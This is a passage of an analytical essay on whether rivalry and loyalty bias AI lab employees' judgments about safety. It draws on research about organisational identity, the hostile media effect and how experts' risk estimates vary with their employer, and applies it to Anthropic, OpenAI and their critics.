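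Commercial interest may explain Musk's changing opinion of Anthropic. In February 2026 he called its AI "misanthropic and evil", but in September he wrote that "Dario is right". By then Anthropic had become a major customer for his data centers, according to Berkowitz's report from the same day, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026).

Google DeepMind attracts less hostility today, although OpenAI's founders once feared it more than anyone. Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 because Google's models were catching up, but he and Hassabis have not traded insults as he and Amodei have. Hassabis's sharpest remark in early 2026 was that he was a little surprised OpenAI had moved into advertising so soon. Amodei and Hassabis appeared together amicably at Davos that January.

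This fits the idea that competition turns into rivalry more easily when the people involved have fallen out. In Anthropic's case, it fits the commercial explanation equally well, because Google is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with chips.

Ratings by staff could show whether rivalry adds to favoritism. Suppose lab A competes more closely with lab B than with lab C. Outsiders give B and C safety scores of 5 and 4 out of 10, while A's staff give both a 3. A's staff are then two points below the outsiders on B and one point below on C. General harshness or favoritism toward A would lower both scores equally, so the extra point is specific to B. That point might still reflect knowledge of B rather than rivalry, since many of A's staff may have worked there. Researchers could check by comparing former B employees with colleagues who never worked there, though those colleagues would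 have heard the former employees' stories.

### Whether researchers share their leaders' feelings

Chief executives have commercial reasons to attack a competitor, and Anthropic's commercials were meant to win customers. Even the agreement in September may have been partly self-interested, since Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Amodei's memo is better evidence of real feeling because he wrote it for his own staff. It also shows one way a leader's opinion of a rival reaches researchers.

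Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw expected rivalry between two influential people to sometimes spread to their organizations, but thought that less committed members might not adopt it. The close agreement between players, coaches and student journalists suggests that rivalry spreads easily in college sports. But athletes are unusually loyal to their teams and, unlike many AI researchers, rarely have friends at a rival organization whom they used to work with.

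Some researchers have openly sided with a competitor. In March 2026, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google signed a court filing that supported Anthropic against the Pentagon. In July 2025, Boaz Barak of OpenAI and a researcher at Anthropic both criticized xAI for how it released its Grok 4 model. Barak said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. These groups are small and self-selected, but they show that researchers can agree about safety even when their leaders are feuding.

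Friendships with people at another lab don't necessarily produce trust in that lab. A researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic may admire former colleagues and still distrust Altman, perhaps because those colleagues complained about him. If the distrust Zarkesh describes is mostly of leaders, friendships among researchers will do little to reduce it. Distrust of leaders matters because they decide whether to release a model or keep an agreement.

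### When rivalry helps safety

Rivalry can improve safety work. Altman matched Amodei's promise on outside evaluators in two and a half hours, and a regulator would probably have taken longer to get the same result. Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw suggest that rivalry is most beneficial when effort matters most, nobody needs to cooperate with the rival, and there are few opportunities for risky or unethical behavior. Looking for flaws in a competitor's model nearly meets these conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025.

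In *We Take More Risks When We Compete Against Rivals*, Kilduff, To and colleagues recommend that managers in fields such as technology use rivalry to encourage risk-taking. That may be good advice for a company designing a new phone, but it is alarming for an AI lab deciding whether to shorten the safety tests on its own model before release.

Competing on safety can also reward the wrong practices. Amodei asks recruits to tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates who want to fit in may name a practice they barely care about, and that rivals may then copy it, though he thinks the effects are usually good.

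An agreement to slow down would require trust as well as imitation. Zarkesh points out that some cases would be ambiguous even with outside evaluators, so each lab would have to trust the others to respect the spirit of the deal. He expects reasonable objections to almost any mechanism, and thinks Anthropic may find it hard to separate those objections from its competitive interests. Rivalry would make that harder, because a concession that sets two labs back equally can feel like a defeat to each.

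## How members react to criticism and press coverage

One item on Mael's questionnaire is the statement that criticism of the organization feels like a personal insult. People who agree have a motive to reject criticism whether or not it is right. If favoritism explains part of safety researchers' confidence in their lab, it should also affect how they respond when journalists, campaigners or former colleagues criticize the lab. But some criticism is wrong, and people who know a lab well may be quicker to notice the errors.

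### The Port Authority and the bus terminal

*Keeping an Eye on the Mirror* (1991), by Jane Dutton and Janet Dukerich, follows New York's Port Authority through years of bad publicity. It examines how the agency had dealt since 1982 with the homeless people living in its bus terminal and other buildings, drawing on interviews with 25 employees, internal documents and press coverage.

At first, Port Authority managers left homelessness to the police. They saw the Port Authority as a professional, technical organization that ran bridges, tunnels and airports and was unsuited to social work. They held this view for several years while the number of homeless people grew and the newspapers became more hostile. By the end of the decade, the Port Authority was helping to set up drop-in centers and quietly pressing other agencies to do more.

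Dutton and Dukerich argue that employees' idea of the organization influenced both stages. At first it made helping homeless people look like somebody else's job. Later, employees who were proud of the Port Authority's ethics and high standards were upset to see it portrayed as callous, which gave them a reason to act. The study covers only one organization. Homelessness in its buildings was also getting worse, so the Port Authority might have changed its policy without any bad press.

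If the same is true of AI labs, criticism will hurt most when it concerns a quality the staff are proud of. Most researchers at Anthropic could dismiss a complaint about customer support, but would find an accusation of recklessness much harder to ignore. They might defend the lab or try to change it, and the Port Authority's staff did both at different times.

### Business schools and a bad ranking

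In 1992 *Business Week* ranked American business schools by surveying their graduates and the companies that recruited them. *Members' Responses to Organizational Identity Threats* (1996), by Kimberly Elsbach and Roderick Kramer, used interviews and records to study the reaction at eight of the top twenty schools. The rankings threatened many members' view of their school by casting doubt on qualities they considered central to it and by challenging their beliefs about where it stood among its competitors.

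Members responded by stressing categories and comparisons that the magazine had ignored. A professor whose school had done badly overall could point out that it was one of the best at a public university, or that it was known for research, which the survey didn't measure. Members could then keep a high opinion of their school without disputing the ranking's numbers. How much they relied on such comparisons depended on how far the ranking clashed with what they already believed about the school.

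Changing the comparison can be fair. A school devoted to research can reasonably object to being judged by a customer satisfaction survey, but the objection looks more like an excuse if nobody at the school described it as a research school until the results came out. Mistral's complaint that the AI Safety Index penalizes open models passes this test, because Mistral was releasing open models years before the Future of Life Institute graded it.

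Lab staff who dislike their company's safety grade can judge it instead by how often its models refuse harmful requests, how much safety research it publishes or how many people it employs to do that research. An observer can check whether they used the same measure before the bad grade, and whether they still accept it when a rival scores better on it.

### Six responses to a threatened identity

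Jennifer Petriglieri reviewed research on how individuals cope with such experiences in *Under Threat* (2011). She defined an identity threat as an experience that a person takes to indicate potential harm to the value, meaning or expression of an identity. She distinguished six responses, which might look like this in a safety researcher whose lab is under attack:

- derogation, which means condemning the source of the threat, for example by calling the critics publicity seekers;
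- concealment, such as not telling people at a party where one works;
- positive distinctiveness, which means trying to change the critics' minds by describing the lab's virtues;
- meaning change, such as coming to see the job as reforming a flawed company from inside;
- importance change, such as thinking of oneself mainly as a scientist and only incidentally as an employee of the lab;
- exit, which means giving up the identity, usually by resigning.

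Petriglieri's article describes six responses to a threatened identity, three that protect the identity and three that alter it. The article is theoretical, so it doesn't show how common each response is. It does suggest that public replies are a biased sample of how staff react, because those who defend the lab online are easy to find, while those who stop mentioning their employer or start caring less about it leave no public record.

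None of the six responses is an assessment of whether the critics are right. A person could respond in any of these ways to a true or false accusation, so an observer can't tell from the response alone whether the accusation is true.

### The same words from inside and outside

People take criticism of their group better from a fellow member than from an outsider. Matthew Hornsey, Tina Oppes and Alicia Svensson (2002) showed this in *"It's OK if we say it, but you can't"*. They gave Australians the same critical comments about Australia, but told some that the speaker was Australian and others that the speaker was foreign. Participants who believed the speaker was Australian were less offended and thought better of the speaker. Hornsey calls this the intergroup sensitivity effect.

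Members seem to take criticism better from insiders mainly because they trust insiders' motives more, rather than because insiders know more about the group. In a 2004 study by Hornsey and Armin Imani, foreign critics of Australia gained little from having a lot of experience of the country. Participants cared more about whether the critic meant to be constructive, and they were more willing to believe this of another Australian. In other experiments published that year, Hornsey and his colleagues found that insiders lost their advantage if they seemed to feel little attachment to the group.

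Wounded pride may not fully explain why people prefer criticism from insiders. Robbie Sutton, Tracey Elder and Karen Douglas reported in 2006 that people also prefer it when the target is a group they don't belong to. People may be applying a social convention about who is allowed to criticize whom, even when they don't feel threatened. Judging critics by their motives can also be sensible when there is no way to check their claims, since someone who wants to do harm is more likely to exaggerate.

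At an AI lab it isn't always clear who counts as an outsider. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". A safety researcher at Anthropic who identifies with that community may hear this as a rebuke from a peer, while a colleague in sales may hear it as criticism from a rival's former employee. If Hornsey's findings carry over, the researcher will take the remark better than the colleague, provided Adler still seems to wish the company well.

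Researchers could test this with a version of the name-swapping experiment. They would give all the staff the same paragraph of criticism, but tell one group that a current colleague wrote it, another that a former colleague did, and a third that a competitor's employee did. The results would not show which group judged the paragraph correctly.

### Coverage that both sides find hostile

*The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), by Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, is the classic study of how partisans see the news. The researchers showed 144 Stanford students segments from American television news about the massacre of September 1982, in which a Lebanese militia allied with Israel killed civilians in two Palestinian refugee camps in Beirut. Of the students, 68 were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab, and the rest were neutral or had mixed views.

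Pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same news footage, and each group thought it was biased against their own side. Neutral students' ratings fell in between. Both groups also expected the coverage to turn undecided viewers against their side. Students who knew more about the conflict tended to see more bias against their side, which suggests that AI researchers' knowledge of the subject may not make them impartial when they read news about their lab.

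The two sides disagreed about what they had seen as well as how to judge it. Pro-Arab students recalled more favorable than unfavorable references to Israel, while pro-Israeli students recalled the opposite. This leaves several possible causes, which *Why Partisans See Mass Media as Biased* (Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart, 2004) set out to separate:

- **Memory.** Partisans remember the hostile parts of a report better than the friendly parts.
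- **Categorization.** Both sides remember the same passage, but each considers it hostile to its own side.
- **Different standards.** Both sides agree on which passages favor whom, but each thinks the other side's arguments are invalid or irrelevant and should have been left out.

Schmitt and her colleagues tested these explanations on supporters and opponents of genetically modified food, and only categorization seemed to explain the effect. Applied to an AI lab, this means that an OpenAI employee and a critic could both remember a sentence saying the company shortened its safety tests, but disagree about whether the sentence was neutral reporting or an attack. Rereading the article would not settle their disagreement.

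Glenn Hansen and Hyunjung Kim pooled 34 studies in *Is the Media Biased Against Me?* (2011) and found a moderate average correlation, about 0.30, between partisanship and perceived bias. Partisanship therefore accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in how biased people thought the coverage was, which leaves room for other influences, including how biased the coverage actually was.

The effect also seems to depend on who will see the criticism. In another experiment on genetically modified food, Gunther and Schmitt presented the same text as either a newspaper article or a student's essay. Partisans saw the article as hostile, but not the essay. This may be because people worry about how a wide audience will react. If so, a lab's staff would see a critical story in a national newspaper as more slanted than the same argument on a colleague's blog.

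No published experiment appears to have tested for the effect in employees reading about their employer. The closest equivalent to the Beirut study would use an article comparing Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers could ask staff at both companies, and people unconnected to either, to rate its slant from −5 (against Anthropic) to +5 (against OpenAI). If Anthropic's staff averaged −2 and OpenAI's +2, at least one group would be wrong. Results from an article about only one company would be harder to interpret, since staff who found it hostile might be right.

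### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, even though the company itself warns that such AI could escape human control. They also say Anthropic has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation while using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. They call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good."

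By November 24 more than 1,000 people had signed, according to *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's own newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points out that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include safety researchers such as Nate Soares and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, such as Guillaume Verdon. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart and several Fields Medal-winning mathematicians also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, came close to an accusation of in-group favoritism when he said that all of the signatories recognized the danger of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

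A single bias against Anthropic is unlikely to explain such a mixed list, but the signatories probably have different complaints. Soares thinks the technology threatens everyone's life, while Verdon is unlikely to object to speed. Some also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Hendrycks has advised xAI. Others, such as the mathematicians, have no obvious stake but also no special knowledge of Anthropic's precautions. The signatories' motives and expertise matter little for charges that anyone can check.

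The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the announcement accompanying the statement, describes a gap between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. Constantin reports its more specific charges, including that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. The evidence on most charges is mixed.

| Charge | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
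|---|---|---|
| Races to build self-improving AI first | Anthropic spends heavily on speeding up AI research | Amodei called for a slower pace in September |
| Quietly weakened its safety pledges | In February it dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own | It published the new policy |
| Lobbied for self-serving regulation | Its draft bill would have overridden much of state law | Amodei says it argued for a stronger SB 53 than California passed |
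| Uses safety branding to court investors and others | Its president stressed its safety-first culture on the day it went public | It has given up sales and time for safety, so the branding has some basis |

An employee could accept the second charge and still object to the word "quietly", but anyone who denied that the pledge had changed at all would be wrong, whatever they thought of the critics.

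The conclusion that Anthropic is not a safe AI company can mean that the company falls short of an absolute standard or that it is worse than its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic the highest grade of nine companies, but only a C+. Mowshowitz similarly writes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be inadequate. Anthropic's staff may think they have refuted the statement by showing that other labs are worse, which the signatories never denied.

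The organizers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but they single out Anthropic because they believe it alone portrays itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation to advance its commercial and political ambitions. People often ask Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US and signed the statement, why she attacks Anthropic when there are worse companies. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she replies that Anthropic does the same harm as the others and also spreads the idea that superintelligence can be built safely, as long as Anthropic builds it.

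Anthropic's staff can fairly object that a lab that promises more is easier to accuse of hypocrisy, but a lab with no safety plan may be more dangerous. If the aim is to warn investors about danger, a statement about xAI would be more justified than one about Anthropic. Elmore would answer that xAI doesn't reassure anyone. Whether she is right depends on how much Anthropic's reputation weakens support for stopping, which neither she nor the company has measured.

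### How Anthropic answered its critics

Anthropic does not seem to have answered the statement directly. Ten days after the statement came out, a spokesperson told Nolan, who was writing about the company's break with the safety movement, that Anthropic had tried to create a race to the top on safety and remained true to its vision. This reply describes the company's intentions rather than the actions the signatories are complaining about.

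Anthropic's replies to similar criticism that autumn are more informative. They came from executives and spokespeople, whose job includes defending the company, so they may not reflect what its safety researchers think. Some staff have publicly sided with a critic.

Amodei answered Nathan Calvin's list of complaints partly on the merits, with factual claims about the same subjects. He wrote that Anthropic had backed the AI regulation bill SB 53 when doing so was politically dangerous, and that the company was not the reason the law wasn't stronger. He also wrote that Anthropic had blocked possible attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons, which is a reason for its strict safeguards. These claims could be wrong, but they are the right kind of answer because evidence could confirm or refute them.

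Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, also gave a substantive reply when the company's draft bill leaked. He said that congressional offices had wanted to see its existing proposals in legislative language, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought that Cimino addressed specific, marginal concerns without acknowledging the central problem, which was the bill itself and the decision to circulate it. He reasoned that a draft sent to Congress shows what a company would accept. Cimino's explanation makes the bill easier to understand but doesn't answer that objection.

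One response to criticism is to change the comparison. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, a spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). That may well be true, but Coxon had written that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and being ahead of the industry is no defense if the whole industry is reckless. The company also cited its responsible scaling policy, but seven months earlier it had removed the policy's commitment to pause unilaterally.

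Amodei responded similarly on television when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, writing as So8res, Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic, an interpretation Coxon disowned almost immediately. Amodei's interpretation had some basis, since Coxon criticized both OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune reported that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilization, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well. But Coxon also said that Anthropic's staff were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible. He was describing the same belief as Zarkesh, and criticizing Anthropic in particular.

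**Attack on motives.** None of these replies accused the critics of bad faith. Amodei told Calvin that his comments were honest and meant to be constructive, and wrote that something would be wrong if people did not harshly criticize a company of Anthropic's size almost every day. This fits Hornsey's finding that people listen to critics they consider constructive. It was also a sensible way to answer a respected campaigner in public, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic's staff discuss critics among themselves.

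The critics questioned motives more than the company did. Calling regulation "self-serving" is a claim about why Anthropic wants it, and some of the company's opponents in government have made that claim more bluntly. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025).

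Amodei accepted three of Calvin's nine criticisms, but in Mowshowitz's reading he seems to think that a company making many decisions should expect some errors. He conceded nothing about the strategy, and wrote that many of the things Calvin criticized followed from it. Both a fair-minded person who thought the strategy was right and a biased person giving up minor points to protect the important one would answer this way.

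### OpenAI and a subpoena

Calvin had already argued publicly with OpenAI. In October 2025, when he was Encode's general counsel, he wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime to serve him with a subpoena from the company. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI's restructuring in court. OpenAI wanted Calvin's private messages about SB 53, among other things, and he accused it of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics of its lobbying.

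Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the criticism on its merits by arguing that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had commented on how to fit it with other rules. He also raised doubts about Encode's motives, stressing that it had come out quickly in support of Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode. But Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI, wrote that the affair didn't seem great.

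Kwon's question about funding was more than an insult, because any funding from a competitor for a campaign against OpenAI would have been relevant to the lawsuit. But Calvin was objecting to the demand for his private messages about a state law, and such funding would not have justified that demand. To answer him, Kwon would have had to explain what the messages had to do with Musk.

Kwon was much less friendly to Calvin than Amodei was a year later, but the circumstances were too different to show that Anthropic takes criticism better. Encode had sided against OpenAI in a lawsuit, and Calvin was accusing the company of intimidation. He had taken no such step against Anthropic, and some of the nine items he gave Amodei were easy to concede.

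### When it is right to reject criticism

Some popular criticism of AI companies is wrong, and their staff are right to reject it. One example is the theory that the companies invented the danger of AI to raise their share prices or to persuade governments to ban smaller competitors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) points out that the leaders of these companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10 percent or higher.

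Albergotti, a technology journalist, reached a similar conclusion about Sacks's accusation. Judging from long experience of corporate spin, he thought Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti cites, agrees that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried, but thinks this makes the company hypocritical for continuing to build AI. Alexander's evidence also leaves room for criticism, because it refutes the claim that the warnings are invented but not the claim that Anthropic benefits from them. An employee who has often heard the first claim may reject the second out of habit.

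The frequency with which staff reject criticism is therefore a poor measure of bias. Suppose that a share *v* of the criticism a lab receives is valid. If its staff reject a fraction *m* of the valid criticism and a fraction *c* of the invalid criticism, the share they reject overall is

R = vm + (1 − v)c

Careful but fallible staff might reject 20 percent of valid criticism and 80 percent of invalid criticism. They would then reject 50 percent of all criticism if half of it were valid, and 74 percent if only a tenth were. They would look much more defensive in the second case, although they would be judging just as well. Blindly loyal staff who rejected 74 percent of both valid and invalid criticism would have the same overall rate.

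To tell these groups apart, researchers would need to know which criticisms were valid. They could use documents to check factual criticisms, such as a claim that a company dropped a pledge, and include predictions whose outcomes are now known. For broader charges, they could ask a panel to judge the evidence without knowing which lab it concerned. They would then compare how often staff rejected valid criticism of their own lab and of its rivals. If Anthropic's staff rejected 60 percent of the valid criticism of Anthropic and 20 percent of the valid criticism of OpenAI, the quality of the criticism could not explain the gap. Staff might still have had better information about one company, so researchers would need to give them the same evidence in both cases.

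Individuals can do a simpler version of this before they know the answer. An Anthropic employee who denies that the company is racing to build self-improving AI could write down what the company would do if the charge were true, such as shortening its promised 14-day wait when a competitor pulls ahead. If the company later did that, the employee would have to admit the charge was right or explain why the prediction was a bad test.

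## Whether an employer changes how experts judge risk

Researchers have found that specialists in workplace health, toxicology and nuclear waste who work for an industry tend to see less danger in its products than university scientists do. Interviews with AI researchers suggest that lab staff, by contrast, think AI more dangerous than academics do. Any bias from working at a lab may therefore affect how staff compare the labs more than how dangerous they think the technology is.

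### Tumors in rats and cancer in people

In the late 1970s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a standard for identifying and regulating substances that cause cancer. Frances Lynn suspected that politics and employers influenced which technical assumptions scientists accepted, even though the arguments at the agency's hearings sounded scientific. To test this, Lynn interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists from industry, government and universities for *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks* (1986).

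Lynn asked whether a substance that clearly causes tumors in laboratory animals should count as a carcinogen that poses a risk to humans. Twenty-seven percent of industry scientists said it should, compared with 52 percent of university scientists and 69 percent of government scientists. Lynn also asked whether carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm. Eighty percent of industry scientists believed they do, compared with 37 percent of government scientists. A National Academy of Sciences committee had found no conclusive biological evidence either way, so the scientists' answers about thresholds rested on assumptions.

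The industry scientists were not indifferent to health. Eighty-nine percent of them supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose as a result.

In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) put a similar question to American toxicologists. They asked whether the toxicologists agreed that if a study produces evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. An abridged version by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic gives the sample as 170 members of the Society of Toxicology. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the question in follow-up surveys of 150 toxicologists in Canada in 1993 (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) and 312 in Britain (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996).

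| Percentage who thought cancer in animals indicates a risk to humans | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| US occupational health scientists | 27 | 52 | 69 |
| US toxicologists | 22 | 49 | 53 |
| Canadian toxicologists | 42 | 58 | 56 |
| British toxicologists | 30 | 39 | 35 |

Industry scientists were the least likely to agree in all four surveys, but the gap varied a lot. Among toxicologists, the gap between industry and universities was 27 percentage points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, so the 16-point gap could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain why the gap was in the same direction in every survey.

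The toxicologists also judged a more general statement, that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. In Canada, 68 percent of industry toxicologists and 72 percent of academics agreed. When the statement specified that an animal study had found cancer, agreement fell by 26 points in industry and 13 points at universities. In Britain it fell by 22 points in industry and rose by 2 at universities. Industry toxicologists seem to have trusted animal tests about as much as academics did, or more, except when the results were unwelcome.

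This apparent double standard has a possible innocent explanation. Most British toxicologists, regardless of employer, thought animal studies overestimate the risk to humans because some effects occur only at very high doses. Those in industry had more experience of testing and may have seen this more often. Agreement also fell by 15 points among British government toxicologists, who had no products to defend.

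### Nuclear waste

Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear energy and waste. They appear to have used a survey of American Association for the Advancement of Science members in Colorado and New Mexico, which Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues describe in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*. Respondents rated four activities, from producing nuclear energy to storing the waste permanently, on a five-point scale from extreme risk to no risk. The average rating for each activity was close to the midpoint, "some risk".

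Scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked for federal organizations, for private research laboratories, or as business consultants. The differences were statistically significant and did not depend on the scientists' field.

Federal employees were among the less worried here, while government scientists had been the most cautious in Lynn's study. The employer's connection to the hazard may explain this difference better than whether the employer is public or private. Colorado and New Mexico both have large federal facilities that produce or use nuclear materials, so some of these scientists probably worked for the organizations that made the waste. Many of Lynn's government scientists worked in a field where the government's main job was to protect workers.

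### Why scientists with different employers might disagree anyway

An employer can look influential simply because it hires people from particular disciplines. Barke and Jenkins-Smith found that life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. A company of mostly engineers would therefore have a less worried staff than a university biology department, even if neither had changed anyone's mind. But the gap between employers remained when Barke and Jenkins-Smith accounted for field, so discipline can't fully explain it.

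Politics is harder to rule out. Most of Lynn's industry scientists called themselves conservative, and 74 percent had voted for Ronald Reagan. Among respondents who had voted for either Reagan or Jimmy Carter, Reagan won 63 percent of those who believed in thresholds and about 30 percent of those who did not. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, proposed that some elite groups' concern about new technologies partly expresses a deeper criticism of American society. However, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that ideology was an important predictor of legislators' views on the risks of nuclear waste, but not of scientists' views.

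Lynn took account of age, sex, region, religion and family background, and the differences between employers remained. But conservative scientists may have chosen industry, or scientists may have become more conservative after working there. Interviews conducted at a single point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

The British survey contains a better clue that self-selection matters. University toxicologists were more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in alcohol and in suntanning, by more than 15 percentage points each. A toxicologist at a chemical company has no obvious reason to defend suntanning. People who worry less about risks in general may be more willing to work in industry, or more likely to get a job there.

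Gender could also contribute, because women saw more risk than men in nearly every hazard and made up 38 percent of the academics and 23 percent of the industry toxicologists. But if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to call something risky, this 15-point difference in staffing would produce a gap of only 3 points (0.15 × 20) between academics and industry toxicologists.

The surveys therefore show that experts' views of risk vary with their employer, but not that the employer causes the difference. The surveys are most relevant to questions about AI on which the evidence is weak. Slovic's *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that values and ideology influence scientists' views too, particularly at the limits of their expertise, and the chance that a future AI system will escape human control is far beyond those limits.

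### What AI experts say in surveys

An early comparison of AI experts by employer found that lab staff were the most supportive of precautions. For *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society to judge 50 safety and governance practices, and 51 replied. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), support averaged 1.54 among lab experts, 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 at universities. Lab experts' overall support differed significantly from that of each other group, but the differences were not statistically significant for any single practice.

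This doesn't show that lab experts thought AI was more dangerous, because the survey asked what labs should do, not how great the risk was. Lab experts may also have endorsed things their employers already did. The researchers chose people for their knowledge of safety and governance, so the lab group wasn't representative of lab staff in general. Of the 12 lab employees who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI.

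Two of the three least popular practices would directly involve rival labs. One was letting their researchers examine a powerful model before its release. The other, the least popular of all, was notifying them before releasing one. Both still had more support than opposition.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and divided them into safety researchers, academics and people in industry. The experts rated their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). People in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57.

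The small gap between industry and academia is in the direction we would expect from the toxicology surveys. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is more than five times as large, so what people work on seems to matter much more than who pays them. These figures are rough because only a tenth of the people invited replied, the industry group was not limited to frontier labs, and most of the few safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. People who already worry about AI are more likely to apply for a fellowship on its dangers.

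Self-selection can greatly affect estimates of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event gave a median chance of about 50 percent that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median among AI researchers in a 2023 survey was 5 percent. The wording and timing of the question also differed, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are unlikely to be representative of AI researchers.

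Interviews from August and September 2025 give a clearer picture of frontier lab staff. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) spoke to 25 researchers, including seven at frontier labs, four who had left one and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to such automation, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles and were more skeptical of explosive growth.

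The interviewees offered several explanations for the divide. Lab researchers said they had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another, and that their leaders encouraged discussion of the danger. Academics described a culture that rewards skepticism, and one said that raising such ideas could get a person derided as a crackpot. Some lab researchers also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs, the same kind of self-selection that complicates the toxicology surveys. Skeptics pointed out that labs depend on investors and have a reason to exaggerate what their technology can do.

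A belief that AI will soon be extremely powerful can benefit an AI company even if it makes the technology sound dangerous, whereas a chemical company gains nothing when its toxicologists say that its products are more potent than people think. This makes it hard to predict whether an AI lab would bias its staff's estimates of risk up or down, or to treat a high estimate as proof of independence.

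Larger recent surveys don't resolve the question. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of risk but reported their answers only in aggregate, which would hide any difference between lab staff and academics. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, treated employees of AI companies as a separate group but asked about the economy.

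### The same estimate with a different favorite

Respondents in all these surveys judged how dangerous a technology was or what should be done about it. The toxicologists did not compare the safety of their own company's chemicals with that of a competitor's. The case for racing depends on such a comparison, and a person can be badly biased about it while estimating the overall risk impartially.

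Suppose three labs are equally likely to lead when AI becomes dangerous, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent whichever of them leads. An academic who judges this correctly will put the overall risk at 20 percent. An employee of the first lab might think that the chance is 10 percent if their own lab leads and 25 percent if either of the others does. The employee's overall estimate is

(10 + 25 + 25) / 3 = 20 percent

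Both people would give the same answer if they were surveyed about the chance of disaster. But the employee sees a gap of 15 percentage points between the labs where there is none. In the earlier inequality, suppose racing raises the chance of leading by 0.10 and adds a risk of 0.008. The employee would put the benefit of racing at 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, which exceeds the added risk, and conclude that the lab should race even though the true benefit is zero.

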